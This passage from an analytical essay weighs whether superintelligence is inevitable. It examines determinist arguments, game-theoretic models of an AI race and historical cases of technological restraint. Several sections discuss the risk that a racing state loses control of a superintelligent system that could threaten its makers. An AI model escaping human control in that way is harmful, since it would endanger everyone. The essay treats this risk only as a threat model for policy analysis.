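The mechanism assumes that humanity consists of separate competitors. Jan Kulveit, another critic of the Mechanize essay, objects that this could change. He grants that humanity is not currently a very coordinated agent, but he sees a trend towards more intentional action and argues that an intentional civilisation could choose which technologies to develop. The trend may not be real, or fast enough to matter for superintelligence, but a determinist who relies on competition still has to argue that competition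 will continue.

### Do cases from before global competition count?

Dafoe's mechanism gives determinists their best reply to the missing carts and the lost concrete, which is that those societies did not face global competition. The Aztecs could do without wheeled transport as long as nobody with better equipment could reach them. The Spanish and their local allies conquered them within about two years of Cortés's arrival. Even Drago says that stateless societies lacked the kind of competition that produced states elsewhere. The economist Robert Heilbroner similarly thought technical change was "more contingent" before capitalism, because there was no "economic force field" to guide it.

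*No True Scotland*, which quotes Heilbroner, rejects this way of dismissing old cases. Premodern farming societies were not static, and they differed from modern ones mostly in degree. Historians also disagree about what made the Industrial Revolution possible. Their explanations include coal, dense populations, the printing press and a "culture of improvement", and each would make different earlier inventions relevant. Old societies may even be more useful to study because they changed more slowly, so the effects of one invention had time to show before the next arrived. The essay recommends weighing premodern evidence of both convergence and divergence.

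Determinists have good reason to give modern cases more weight, but they must then give less weight to their own older examples. The similarities between the Aztecs and the Spanish, such as street grids and tax officials, also arose before global competition. If determinists set aside the Aztecs' lack of carts for that reason, they must set aside these similarities too, and they lose most of the evidence for the second premise. The case for inevitability would then depend on competition today, and on whether modern rivals can forgo a powerful technology.

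Drago also objects that the position is unfalsifiable. Its defenders can extend the time allowed and argue that perhaps every technology arrives eventually, since wheels are now common in Mexico City and engineers have worked out how to make Roman concrete again. Drago replies that this shows only that technologies spread, not that each society would have invented them. Defenders can also narrow the claim. Barnett and colleagues begin with technologies in general and later limit themselves to those with overwhelming advantages, contrasting nuclear weapons with nuclear power, which has substitutes. If we judge the size of an advantage by whether people built the technology, no example could count against the claim.

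They could avoid this by naming in advance the technologies that have such an advantage, and they do name AI. They argue that because machines could in principle perform any task, a nation that declined to adopt AI would quickly fall far behind. This is a real prediction, but they give no date for full automation, so even a successful thirty-year ban would not prove them wrong.

### Agents or tools

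Barnett and colleagues illustrate the fourth premise, which does not depend on ancient history, with two ways of cleaning a room. A company can give a human cleaner a vacuum or a robotic arm, but every room still needs a person. If it instead builds humanoid robots that clean alone, a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms without workers. Barnett and colleagues think the same reasoning applies to virtually every job.

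This argument about costs is strong if the robot works well enough and the law allows it. Drago looks to the market for an alternative. He argues that people threatened with replacement will pay for tools that keep them competitive, much as an unhealthy diet creates demand for weight-loss drugs. Skilled researchers are also so scarce that their choice of project matters. One reportedly turned down a billion-dollar offer from Meta.

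He admits that the market may not last. Workers can buy such tools only while they have wages, and once enough of them have lost their jobs, the tools may become too expensive to compete. That leaves limited time to develop alternatives, and he offers little evidence that they would stay competitive as AI improves. His objections weaken this premise the least of the four. But it concerns which product would win if companies were free to sell both, and governments sometimes forbid the cheaper one.

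### A disagreement about history

Fisher and Severini think it is typical for a forecast about AI to depend on historical examples such as Aztec carts. They argue that experts who disagree about whether AI will transform society are often disagreeing about how technology has changed in the past, and only secondarily about AI.

Their clearest example is a long dispute between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis, whose research supplied much of Kurzweil's data. Both accept that a single technology tends to follow an S-curve, growing rapidly and then levelling off. Kurzweil holds that each new technology starts a steeper curve, so overall progress keeps accelerating. Modis thinks overall progress may be partway up one big S-curve. The data so far can fit both views, because the early part of an S-curve looks much like an exponential.

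Forecasters have erred both by expecting growth without limit and by expecting it to level off too soon. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, starting from the growth of coal extraction, predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at around 72 per cent. Adoption in the United States has since passed 90 per cent.

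Fisher and Severini identify three questions that any position has to answer: whether non-biological intelligence is possible, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether innovations will outpace bottlenecks. They say that none of the answers can be scientifically proven. That seems too strong, because Modis's forecast publicly failed within two decades, and what AI systems can do bears directly on the first question. But they are right that technical expertise in AI does not make someone an authority on whether societies can refuse a technology.

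Critics of this argument also cite economic research that fits poorly with the idea that technology advances whatever people choose. In a 2020 paper, Nicholas Bloom and three other economists estimated that the productivity of research may be halving about every 13 years. If so, a society has to double its research effort every 13 years to produce new ideas at the same rate. AI that does research could reverse this decline, but until it does, maintaining the pace of invention depends on people deciding to spend more on research.

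## The argument that rivalry makes stopping impossible

If competition pushes societies through the doors that technology opens, the case for inevitability depends on whether today's rivals could hold back together. Many people think that the United States and China could not. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The first state to build superintelligence will be able to dominate the others.
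2. Living under a rival's domination would be worse than running the risks of a race.
3. The rival will not stop, whatever we do.
4. Each state therefore does best by racing, and since states follow their interests, one of them will build it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in a widely read 2024 essay, writing that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". That year the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued similarly against the Future of Life Institute's call for a prohibition, warning that a moratorium would hand China an enormous advantage. It pointed to Eddie Wu, head of the Chinese company Alibaba, who has announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than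 $53 billion of investment.

That warning is about a country that stops alone. Game theory can help to show whether the rivals could stop together.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) begin with the payoffs they think advocates of racing have in mind. Each cell lists country A's payoff first. The numbers show only how each country ranks the outcomes.

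| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and nothing by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back.

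Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the real situation looks more like this:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A does best by holding back if B holds back, and by racing if B races. This is a trust dilemma. The two stable outcomes, or Nash equilibria, are that both countries hold back or both race, since neither could then gain by changing its own choice alone. If the numbers are taken literally, A should hold back whenever it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that B will.

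In a prisoner's dilemma, a country would race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back, so an agreement has to change the payoffs, for example through penalties. In a trust dilemma, an agreement can work if each side is confident that the other is complying. The argument for inevitability is much stronger if the race is a prisoner's dilemma, but two countries that distrust each other will race even in a trust dilemma.

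### Rivals who cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of how a race affects safety. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise ends in disaster.

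A team gets 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its *enmity* towards the winner if another team succeeds. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, μ, measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is large, a team can rarely overtake a more capable rival by taking more risks.

In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety slightly becomes more likely to win, but it also takes an extra risk in the cases where it would have won anyway. With *n* teams, these effects balance at a safety level of μ / (enmity × *n*), or at full safety if that exceeds 1. Each team therefore chooses less safety as the number of teams or the enmity between them grows.

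The model also has versions in which teams know their own capability or everyone's. Putting μ = 2 and an enmity of 1 into the formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Knowing about capabilities increases the danger because teams can tell when a gamble is worthwhile. A team that knows it is weak will take risks to make up for it. When everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts corners on safety if the second team is close behind. But when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability, adding teams makes a disaster less likely, because only weak teams gamble and the winner of a large field is rarely weak. With μ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 3 per cent for two teams and about 1 per cent for five.

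These results sometimes weaken the case for openness between rivals, but they concern information about who is ahead. Treaty inspectors would mainly check whether a rival is keeping its promise, and in a trust dilemma that knowledge helps.

The model assumes that one team always wins the race, so it doesn't support fatalism. It does suggest that people can change how dangerous the race is. When five teams compete without knowing anyone's capability, including their own, halving the enmity between them cuts the chance of disaster from 60 to 20 per cent.

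### When pausing is in a state's interest

Armstrong and colleagues do not allow a disaster to be worse than the victory of a bitter enemy. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop that restriction and conclude that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest. (Two of the seven work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for one.) Two states each choose to race or to pause, and five quantities determine what they get:

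- *The capability gap*, Δ, is how far the leader is ahead of the laggard. It is 0 when they are equal.
- *The winner's advantage*, W, runs from 0 to 1. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival wins safely, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing.
- *The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence*, C, falls on both states, whichever of them built it. A cost of 2 is twice as large as the benefit of a safe win.
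- *Uncertainty*, σ, determines how far luck can overcome a lead.
- *The safety level*, *s*, is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races. If a racing state wins, there is thus a 15 per cent chance that it loses control. Roussel and colleagues base this figure on surveys of experts.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), which is one half when they are equal. A state that races against a pausing rival gains speed, as if it had added 0.15 to its capability. Its expected payoff is then

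P(win) × [*s* − (1 − *s*)C] + P(lose) × [*r*(1 − W) − (1 − *r*)C],

where *r* is the rival's safety level. The first bracket weighs a safe win against losing control of its own system. The second does the same for the rival's system.

If two equal states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1 both pause, each has a 50 per cent chance of a safe win, so its expected payoff is 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises to about 82 per cent, but a win is worth only 0.85 − 0.15C. Racing and pausing are equally good when 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C) = 0.5, which gives a C of about 1.59. When C is higher than this, a state does better to pause if its rival pauses.

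The same method gives two general thresholds. Let Q be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and let *b* = (1 − *s*) / σ. A state should pause

- if its rival pauses, when C ≥ [W / (1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−*b*)) × Q − 1;
- if its rival races, when C ≥ [*s*W / (1 − *s*)] × (e^*b* − 1) × Q − 1.

With W = 1, they give:

| | Pause if the rival pauses, once C reaches | Pause if the rival races, once C reaches |
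|---|---|---|
| Equal states, σ = 0.1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| Equal states, σ = 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| Leader by 0.1, σ = 0.1 | 0.39 | 4.31 |
| Laggard by 0.1, σ = 0.1 | 2.79 | 13.42 |

Roussel and colleagues sort the possible situations into four "worlds". In *Preemption* the only stable outcome is a race. In *Trust* both a mutual pause and a race are stable. In *Safe Harmony* both states pause. In *Subversion*, which requires a clear lead, the leader pauses but the laggard races to overtake it. For equal states with σ = 0.1, Preemption holds when C is below 1.59, Trust when C is between 1.59 and 8.86, and Safe Harmony when C is above 8.86. With a gap of 0.2, Subversion holds when C is between about 1.35 and 3.56.

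The Trust world covers a wide range, and within it a state's best choice depends heavily on what it expects its rival to do. For equal states at C = 3, each gets 0.50 if both pause and about −0.03 if both race. A state that races while its rival pauses gets 0.33, and one that pauses while its rival races gets −0.19. A state should therefore pause if it thinks its rival is at least about 48 per cent likely to pause.

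A small lead raises the C at which a mutual pause becomes stable, but lowers the C at which the pause no longer depends on trust. A laggard that is 0.1 behind gains 0.15 by racing, which puts it slightly ahead of a pausing leader and raises its chance of winning from 27 to 62 per cent. A mutual pause is therefore stable only once C reaches 2.79. Once C passes 4.31, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard's best reply is to pause too. Between equals, the pause depends on trust until C reaches 8.86.

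Sharing the benefits also helps. If the loser gets 30 per cent of what the winner gets (W = 0.7), the thresholds for equal states with σ = 0.1 fall from 1.59 and 8.86 to 0.81 and 5.91.

### How much the four worlds prove

Nobody can measure C, because it is a judgement about how bad an outcome would be. At W = 1, a government that thinks human extinction no worse than domination by its rival has a C of 0 and will race against an equal rival. A government that thinks extinction ten times as bad, relative to what it hopes to win, will pause even if its rival does not. Each government's choice depends on its own opinion, whether or not that opinion is right.

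Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is rising. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which gathered over 30,000 signatures, the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park later that year, and the safety institutes governments have since founded. They also cite President Biden's executive order on AI safety, but Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Concern among experts and voters does not always reach decision-makers, and Roussel and colleagues accept that competition still dominates.

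A more basic problem is that "pausing" in the model doesn't prevent superintelligence. The two states' chances of winning always add up to one, even when both pause, so one of them always builds it. A pausing state that wins does so with perfect safety, so the choice called a moratorium is closer to development with maximum caution than to a ban. For the same reason, σ only affects who builds superintelligence first, although Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible.

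Suppose that a state that pauses really stops, and so never beats a state that races, and that both equal states value a world without superintelligence at 0.5, with W still equal to 1. If the rival stops, stopping is the best reply once C passes about 2.33, so a mutual ban can still be stable. But if the rival races, racing is better by 0.425 however large C is, because the rival will build the system anyway, with the same 15 per cent risk, and a state that has stopped has no chance of building a safe one first. Safe Harmony disappears, and a high C can produce at most a trust dilemma.

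That conclusion depends on the risk being 15 per cent whether one state races or two. Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests that the rival would take more care with nobody close behind it. If so, stopping unilaterally would reduce the danger and could be worthwhile.

### A race that takes several rounds

A model from the research organisation RAND arrives at the same two possibilities by a simpler route. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, let two equal countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one with less attention to risk. The first country to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c*. A baseline country facing an accelerated one reaches AGI first with probability *x*, which is less than one half. Accelerating is then the better reply to a baseline rival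 if

(0.5 − *x*) × (A − B) > *c*.

For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and *x* is 0.2, the left side is 2.4. A cost of 1 makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. A cost of 4 makes it a coordination game, in which mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable, but the two players do better under mutual restraint.

But if the rival accelerates, a country should always accelerate too, because both countries bear *c* either way. No estimate of the danger is high enough to make restraint worthwhile against a rival that is certain to accelerate. Abraham and colleagues note that the game would change if two accelerating countries created more risk than one.

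They also let the game continue over many rounds, with some probability in each that AGI arrives and ends it. Repetition often helps rivals cooperate, because each can punish the other later for cheating. It works less well here because AGI arrives only once, and after that a cheated country may have no way to punish its rival. Cooperation then depends partly on what countries earn from ordinary AI in the meantime. In the example with a cost of 1, accelerating against a baseline rival brings a net gain of 1.4 if AGI arrives. Suppose both countries commit to one pace until then. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, mutual restraint is stable if the baseline pace earns at least 0.16 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 per cent, it has to earn at least 1.4 more.

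An agreement may be easier to keep while AGI still seems distant, but governments are also less likely to take the danger seriously then.

Abraham and colleagues, Armstrong and colleagues, and Roussel and colleagues all assume that someone will succeed. This is a reasonable simplification for studying a race, but it means none of the three models can be evidence that superintelligence is inevitable. They can show when states would be careful and how one state's choice affects its rival's.

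### Do the reasons for racing count against it?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. But they argue that these assumptions make a race extremely dangerous, for three reasons.

The first danger is war. If superintelligence could disable a nuclear arsenal, a nuclear-armed rival would have reason to attack the project before its completion. The rival would probably notice the project, because something that large uses so much energy and equipment. It might then steal the results, which would end the leader's advantage. If it could not steal them, it would have more reason to attack. The second danger is that a system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would threaten its own makers if they lost control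 of it. A decisive lead also probably requires very rapid progress, which would leave little time to develop methods of control. Finally, the few people who controlled such a system would have power over their fellow citizens as well as over foreigners, so an American project meant to protect democracy might end it.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma. Their argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks the winner of a race would be safe. But they go too far when they suggest that a "non-negligible" chance of disaster is enough to make both states prefer restraint. The expected harm from a disaster also has to outweigh what the states expect to gain or avoid by racing.

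In their example, an American government thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control. It also thinks that if it does not build, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will, which it considers as bad as losing control. So it will build. If an agreement lowered the chance of a Chinese project to 5 per cent, the same government would hold back. Its decision can depend more on its beliefs about China than on how dangerous it thinks the technology is.

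In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) also list war among the dangers, but find it hard to imagine either superpower attacking a nuclear-armed rival over an ostensibly harmless activity. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, though an attack would be more likely if a rival's systems were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

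Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum move from the prisoner's dilemma to the trust dilemma in three steps, starting with the dangers of a race. If development goes twice as fast, alignment researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next replaces it. This weakens the argument from advocates of racing that slowing down would do little for safety because researchers learn most from the most capable systems. Laws and treaties also take time, and faster AI research does not speed them up much. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore lower the payoff of a mutual race from 2 to 1.

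They also doubt that the winner would dominate. An advanced system might easily defeat today's AI without giving its owner a decisive advantage over a rival a few months behind. AI companies cannot currently prevent a determined state from stealing their models, and a state that feared defeat could sabotage the leader. An intelligence explosion might widen the gap quickly, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its system, in which case no state would dominate. They therefore reduce the payoff of racing alone from 4 to 3.

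At that point, they say, racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only of strict dominance. Racing alone and mutual restraint are both worth 3, so a country never does worse by racing, and does better if its rival races. The trust dilemma appears only with the last change, when they raise the payoff of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 because countries that cooperate could do safety research together and agree on common rules. That may well be right, but the result depends on how likely such cooperation is, which they do not try to estimate.

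### Whether the United States and China are racing

People who say "if we stop, China will not" are claiming both that China is trying to build superintelligence first and that it would carry on if the United States stopped. The evidence for the first claim is thin.

American leaders talk about an AI race, but they have not always meant a race to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, key members of the Biden administration feared that China would reach AGI first, and the government restricted exports of advanced chips partly for that reason. Under Trump, however, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. David Sacks, then in charge of AI policy, said that winning means the world runs on American technology rather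 than Chinese. A country can win that contest by selling chips and software, without building superintelligence.

China's published plans put even less emphasis on AGI or superintelligence. As Transformer reports, the AI+ Initiative, the most comprehensive statement of the country's AI strategy, mentions neither. It concentrates on using AI throughout the economy. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has made no concerted effort to centralise compute, which a state project to build AGI would probably need.

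Some evidence points the other way. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Chinese developers have spent far less than American ones, but they have fewer advanced chips and less capital, so low spending may not reflect low ambition. AsiaOne's *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026) reports that both governments consider advances in AI critical to their economic and military competitiveness. A secret programme would also not appear in a published plan.

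Much of the research against the race narrative also goes back to one person, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. He co-wrote the study on which Transformer based its article. (The article discloses that Transformer's main funder also supported organisations that helped shape the Biden administration's China policy.) Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rely on Ó hÉigeartaigh's work when they say there is no race to AGI yet, and Amadori and colleagues quote him as saying that the real race is between companies, most of them American. Others can check most of his evidence because it is public, but the papers that cite it are not independent findings.

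Companies have also had reasons to exaggerate the rivalry. Transformer reports that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that his company needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

The argument from rivalry is somewhat weaker if the main race is between American companies rather than between the United States and China. The US government can impose binding rules on all the companies, but no authority can do the same to both countries.

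The claim that China would carry on alone is harder to dismiss. Even if China is not racing, Chinese companies could keep improving their systems for ordinary commercial reasons and reach superintelligence some years after an American halt. The evidence about China's aims is therefore a good argument against haste, but much weaker support for the idea that the United States could prevent superintelligence by itself.

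China's choices may also depend on what the United States does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that whether a country races depends on its circumstances, and that a government which races may convince its rival that it has to race too. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when the White House published its AI Action Plan in 2025. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety measures.

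In September 2026, the US and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The name is little guide to their aims, because the leaders had simply agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the countries would share methods for testing advanced models and set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He also said they would go on competing. Neither measure limits what anyone may build. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that Trump was reluctant to accept new guardrails because he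 wanted to preserve America's lead.

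## Technologies that were restrained and technologies that were not

Barnett and colleagues argue that governments can easily restrain a technology when people have a substitute that works about as well at a similar price. Countries could do without nuclear power because they could burn coal, oil or gas. Nuclear weapons had no such substitute, so many states built and stockpiled them despite international efforts to stop their spread. Nothing else would do what a superintelligence could do, so the argument implies that nobody will manage to prevent it.

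They also cite three older failures. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored printing in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, but Protestantism kept growing. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the US government classified strong encryption as a munition and prosecuted developers, but the software spread over the internet and the policy collapsed within five years. Each government was trying to control a technology that already existed and whose designs were easy to carry across a border. A trained AI model is a file and is just as easy to copy, but training a new one takes a great deal of hardware.

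### Nuclear weapons

Most countries able to make nuclear weapons have not done so, contrary to the rule and to what experts once expected. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have them by the 1970s. *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, an essay in Asterisk by the nuclear policy specialist Carl Robichaud, traces the warning to a secret study by Defence Secretary Robert McNamara. McNamara thought eight more states might have the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Only China and Israel had it by then. India and South Africa built it later, and the other four never did.

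*When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) counts 31 countries that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme. About half of them started one, and ten acquired deliverable weapons. Nine have them today, because South Africa scrapped the six it had built in 1990–91. According to *The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb* (Liberman, 2001), no other country has dismantled an arsenal it built itself. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their soil in return for economic and security assistance.

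Governments used several means to limit the number of nuclear-armed states. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. After India's test in 1974, exporters of nuclear equipment agreed on rules for selling it. The United States and the Soviet Union protected their allies on condition that those allies did not acquire their own bombs. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, explains the weapon's spread largely by the dealings between suppliers, buyers and the states that try to thwart them. The superpowers did much of this thwarting together during the Cold War, so bitter rivals can cooperate on restraint. But they were restraining other countries, and still had some 57,000 nuclear weapons between them when the Cold War ended.

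Some countries seriously breached the treaty. Iraq, Libya, Syria and Iran pursued secret nuclear programmes, and North Korea joined but later built the bomb. Asterisk concludes that a careful and patient cheater would probably succeed, because the treaty allows countries to enrich uranium for peaceful purposes. On this account, inspections and export controls made the bomb more expensive, but most countries went without it mainly because they decided it was not worth having.

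Barnett and colleagues could reply that an American or Soviet security guarantee was a substitute for having a bomb. For many allies it was. But then whether a substitute exists depends on what governments offer each other as well as on the technology. Sweden, moreover, gave up its nuclear weapons programme without a formal guarantee.

A better objection to the nuclear precedent is that all this restraint began after the first bombs existed. Nine nuclear-armed states instead of 25 is a success if the danger grows with the number of owners. If a single uncontrolled superintelligence could endanger everyone, the same record would be a failure, as the research group AI Impacts points out in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*

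The nuclear agreements are also weakening. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) reports that New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. In May, the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to agree on a final document for the third review conference in a row.

### Biological weapons

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969. In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries signed a convention that banned such weapons. At about the same time, Soviet leaders secretly decided to build a much larger programme of their own, which ran for about two decades. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes how the programme used genetic engineering to create bacteria and viruses better suited to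 warfare than those found in nature. President Boris Yeltsin ordered it to stop and admitted in 1992 that it had violated the convention, but Russian officials later denied that it had ever been offensive.

This case fits the substitutes rule badly. Both superpowers had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so both could have given up germ warfare without weakening themselves much militarily. The United States did, but the Soviet Union expanded its program. Zilinskas attributes the Soviet decision partly to Soviet scientists. The country's biology had fallen behind, and researchers who wanted to bring in genetic engineering pointed to its military uses to get support.

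Mistrust may also have contributed. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' summary of a 900-page study, describes an American disinformation campaign in the late 1960s that falsely implied the United States had a clandestine programme. The campaign may have reinforced a Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped. In a trust dilemma, a state that pretends to cheat gives its rival a reason to cheat. American intelligence on the Soviet programme was so poor in the 1970s that the United States had little chance of proving a violation.

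The Biological Weapons Convention's main weakness is that it still has no way to verify compliance. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told its members this in December 2026, but also credited the convention with helping to prevent a catastrophe for more than fifty years, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that a working group has spent four years on proposals, including some on verification, for a review conference in 2027. In September the group had five days of negotiations left.

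### Cloning, gene editing and the Asilomar rules

Scientists in Scotland cloned a sheep, Dolly, in 1996. Thirty years later, nobody is known to have cloned a person. No binding worldwide treaty forbids it, but many countries do by law, and elsewhere medical regulators and professional disapproval have been enough. Most of the same barriers apply to heritable gene editing, which makes changes to an embryo's DNA that later generations can inherit. The best-known breach came in 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison.

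Barnett and colleagues concede that cloning looks like a genuine counterexample. They answer that cloning would take many decades, if not centuries, to give a country a meaningful competitive advantage, and that only about one generation has passed since it became feasible. This is a fair reply, since a government that forgoes cloning has no reason to fear defeat by a rival's clones next year. But it replaces the substitutes rule with a different one, about how quickly a technology gives an advantage. Superintelligence would probably do so much sooner than cloning, if its makers could control it, so the cloning case gives prohibitionists little support.

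The Asilomar guidelines were a different kind of restraint, because the scientists who made them meant to continue the work. In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some feared accidentally creating a dangerous microbe. In 1974 leading researchers called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments. At the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975, they replaced the halt with guidelines that called for stricter precautions in experiments thought to be riskier and still ruled out the most hazardous ones. The US National Institutes of Health made these guidelines a condition of its grants in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as the experiments proved safer than people had feared.

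The full halt lasted less than a year, and the technology then became the basis of an industry. Asilomar is a precedent for pausing until people understand the risks better, which many advocates of managed development want, but not for giving a technology up. It also did not restrain the Soviet military, which was using the same techniques in its weapons programme.

### Substitutes that people had to develop

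Ozone-depleting chemicals fit the rule best. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments phased out production for nearly all uses, with deadlines of 1996 in rich countries and 2010 everywhere else. They also restricted trade with countries outside the agreement and helped poorer countries pay for the change. In 2018 scientists reported from air measurements that someone was again releasing one of the banned chemicals. Researchers later traced much of the release to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

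Manufacturers could replace CFCs at a tolerable cost. But they brought many of the replacements to market only because they expected governments to restrict CFCs.

Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum in 1987, and Germany decided in 2011 to close its plants. In the United States, AI Impacts reports, safety regulation made plants about ten times as expensive to build. Until around 1970, each doubling of nuclear capacity cut the cost per kilowatt by a constant fraction, as usually happens when engineers gain experience. Regulation and public opposition then reduced the number of plants, so engineers learned less, and nuclear power remained too expensive to compete in many places. Opponents of a technology can therefore make its substitutes look better by preventing engineers from gaining the experience needed to improve it.

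Outright breaches have been rare because nobody can build a nuclear power station in secret. But only some countries held back. France built many plants while Italy built none after its vote, although both could buy coal and gas. Substitutes let countries give up nuclear power, but voters and governments still had to choose to.

Subsidised renewable energy, Drago's example of people steering the order in which technologies are developed, also counts against treating the availability of substitutes as fixed. He argues that fossil fuels, too, had no good substitute for a long time, and that people who saw the damage from these fuels set out to make one. In his view, a technology with terrible side effects creates a market for a version without them.

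For AI, the equivalent would be systems that deliver much of what people want from superintelligence without its dangers. But the energy transition has taken decades, and AI might improve itself over such a period, which coal could not do. Countries also did not have to go without electricity during the transition.

### Resisted temptations

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* examines how much people will give up. It covers cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them. Jeffrey Heninger investigated three: nuclear power, geoengineering and vaccine trials in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers.

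AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that countries which rejected nuclear power lose $1 billion to $10 billion a year, along with 1,000 to 10,000 lives. Geoengineering, such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight, might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century, but climate scientists and campaigners have prevented even small experiments. The paper puts the loss from forgoing deliberate-infection trials of COVID-19 vaccines at trillions of dollars and 100,000 to a million lives, though the group's own summary of the research gives a more cautious figure of many thousands of lives. These are rough orders of magnitude, but they show that people sometimes forgo valuable technologies.

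In the summary, Heninger's colleague attributes much of the restraint to social norms backed by enforceable rules. Regulators also have an incentive to be cautious, because people blame them for approving something harmful but seldom for blocking something useful. But norms can break quickly. After the editor of a major climate journal defied the taboo on researching geoengineering, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold within two years.

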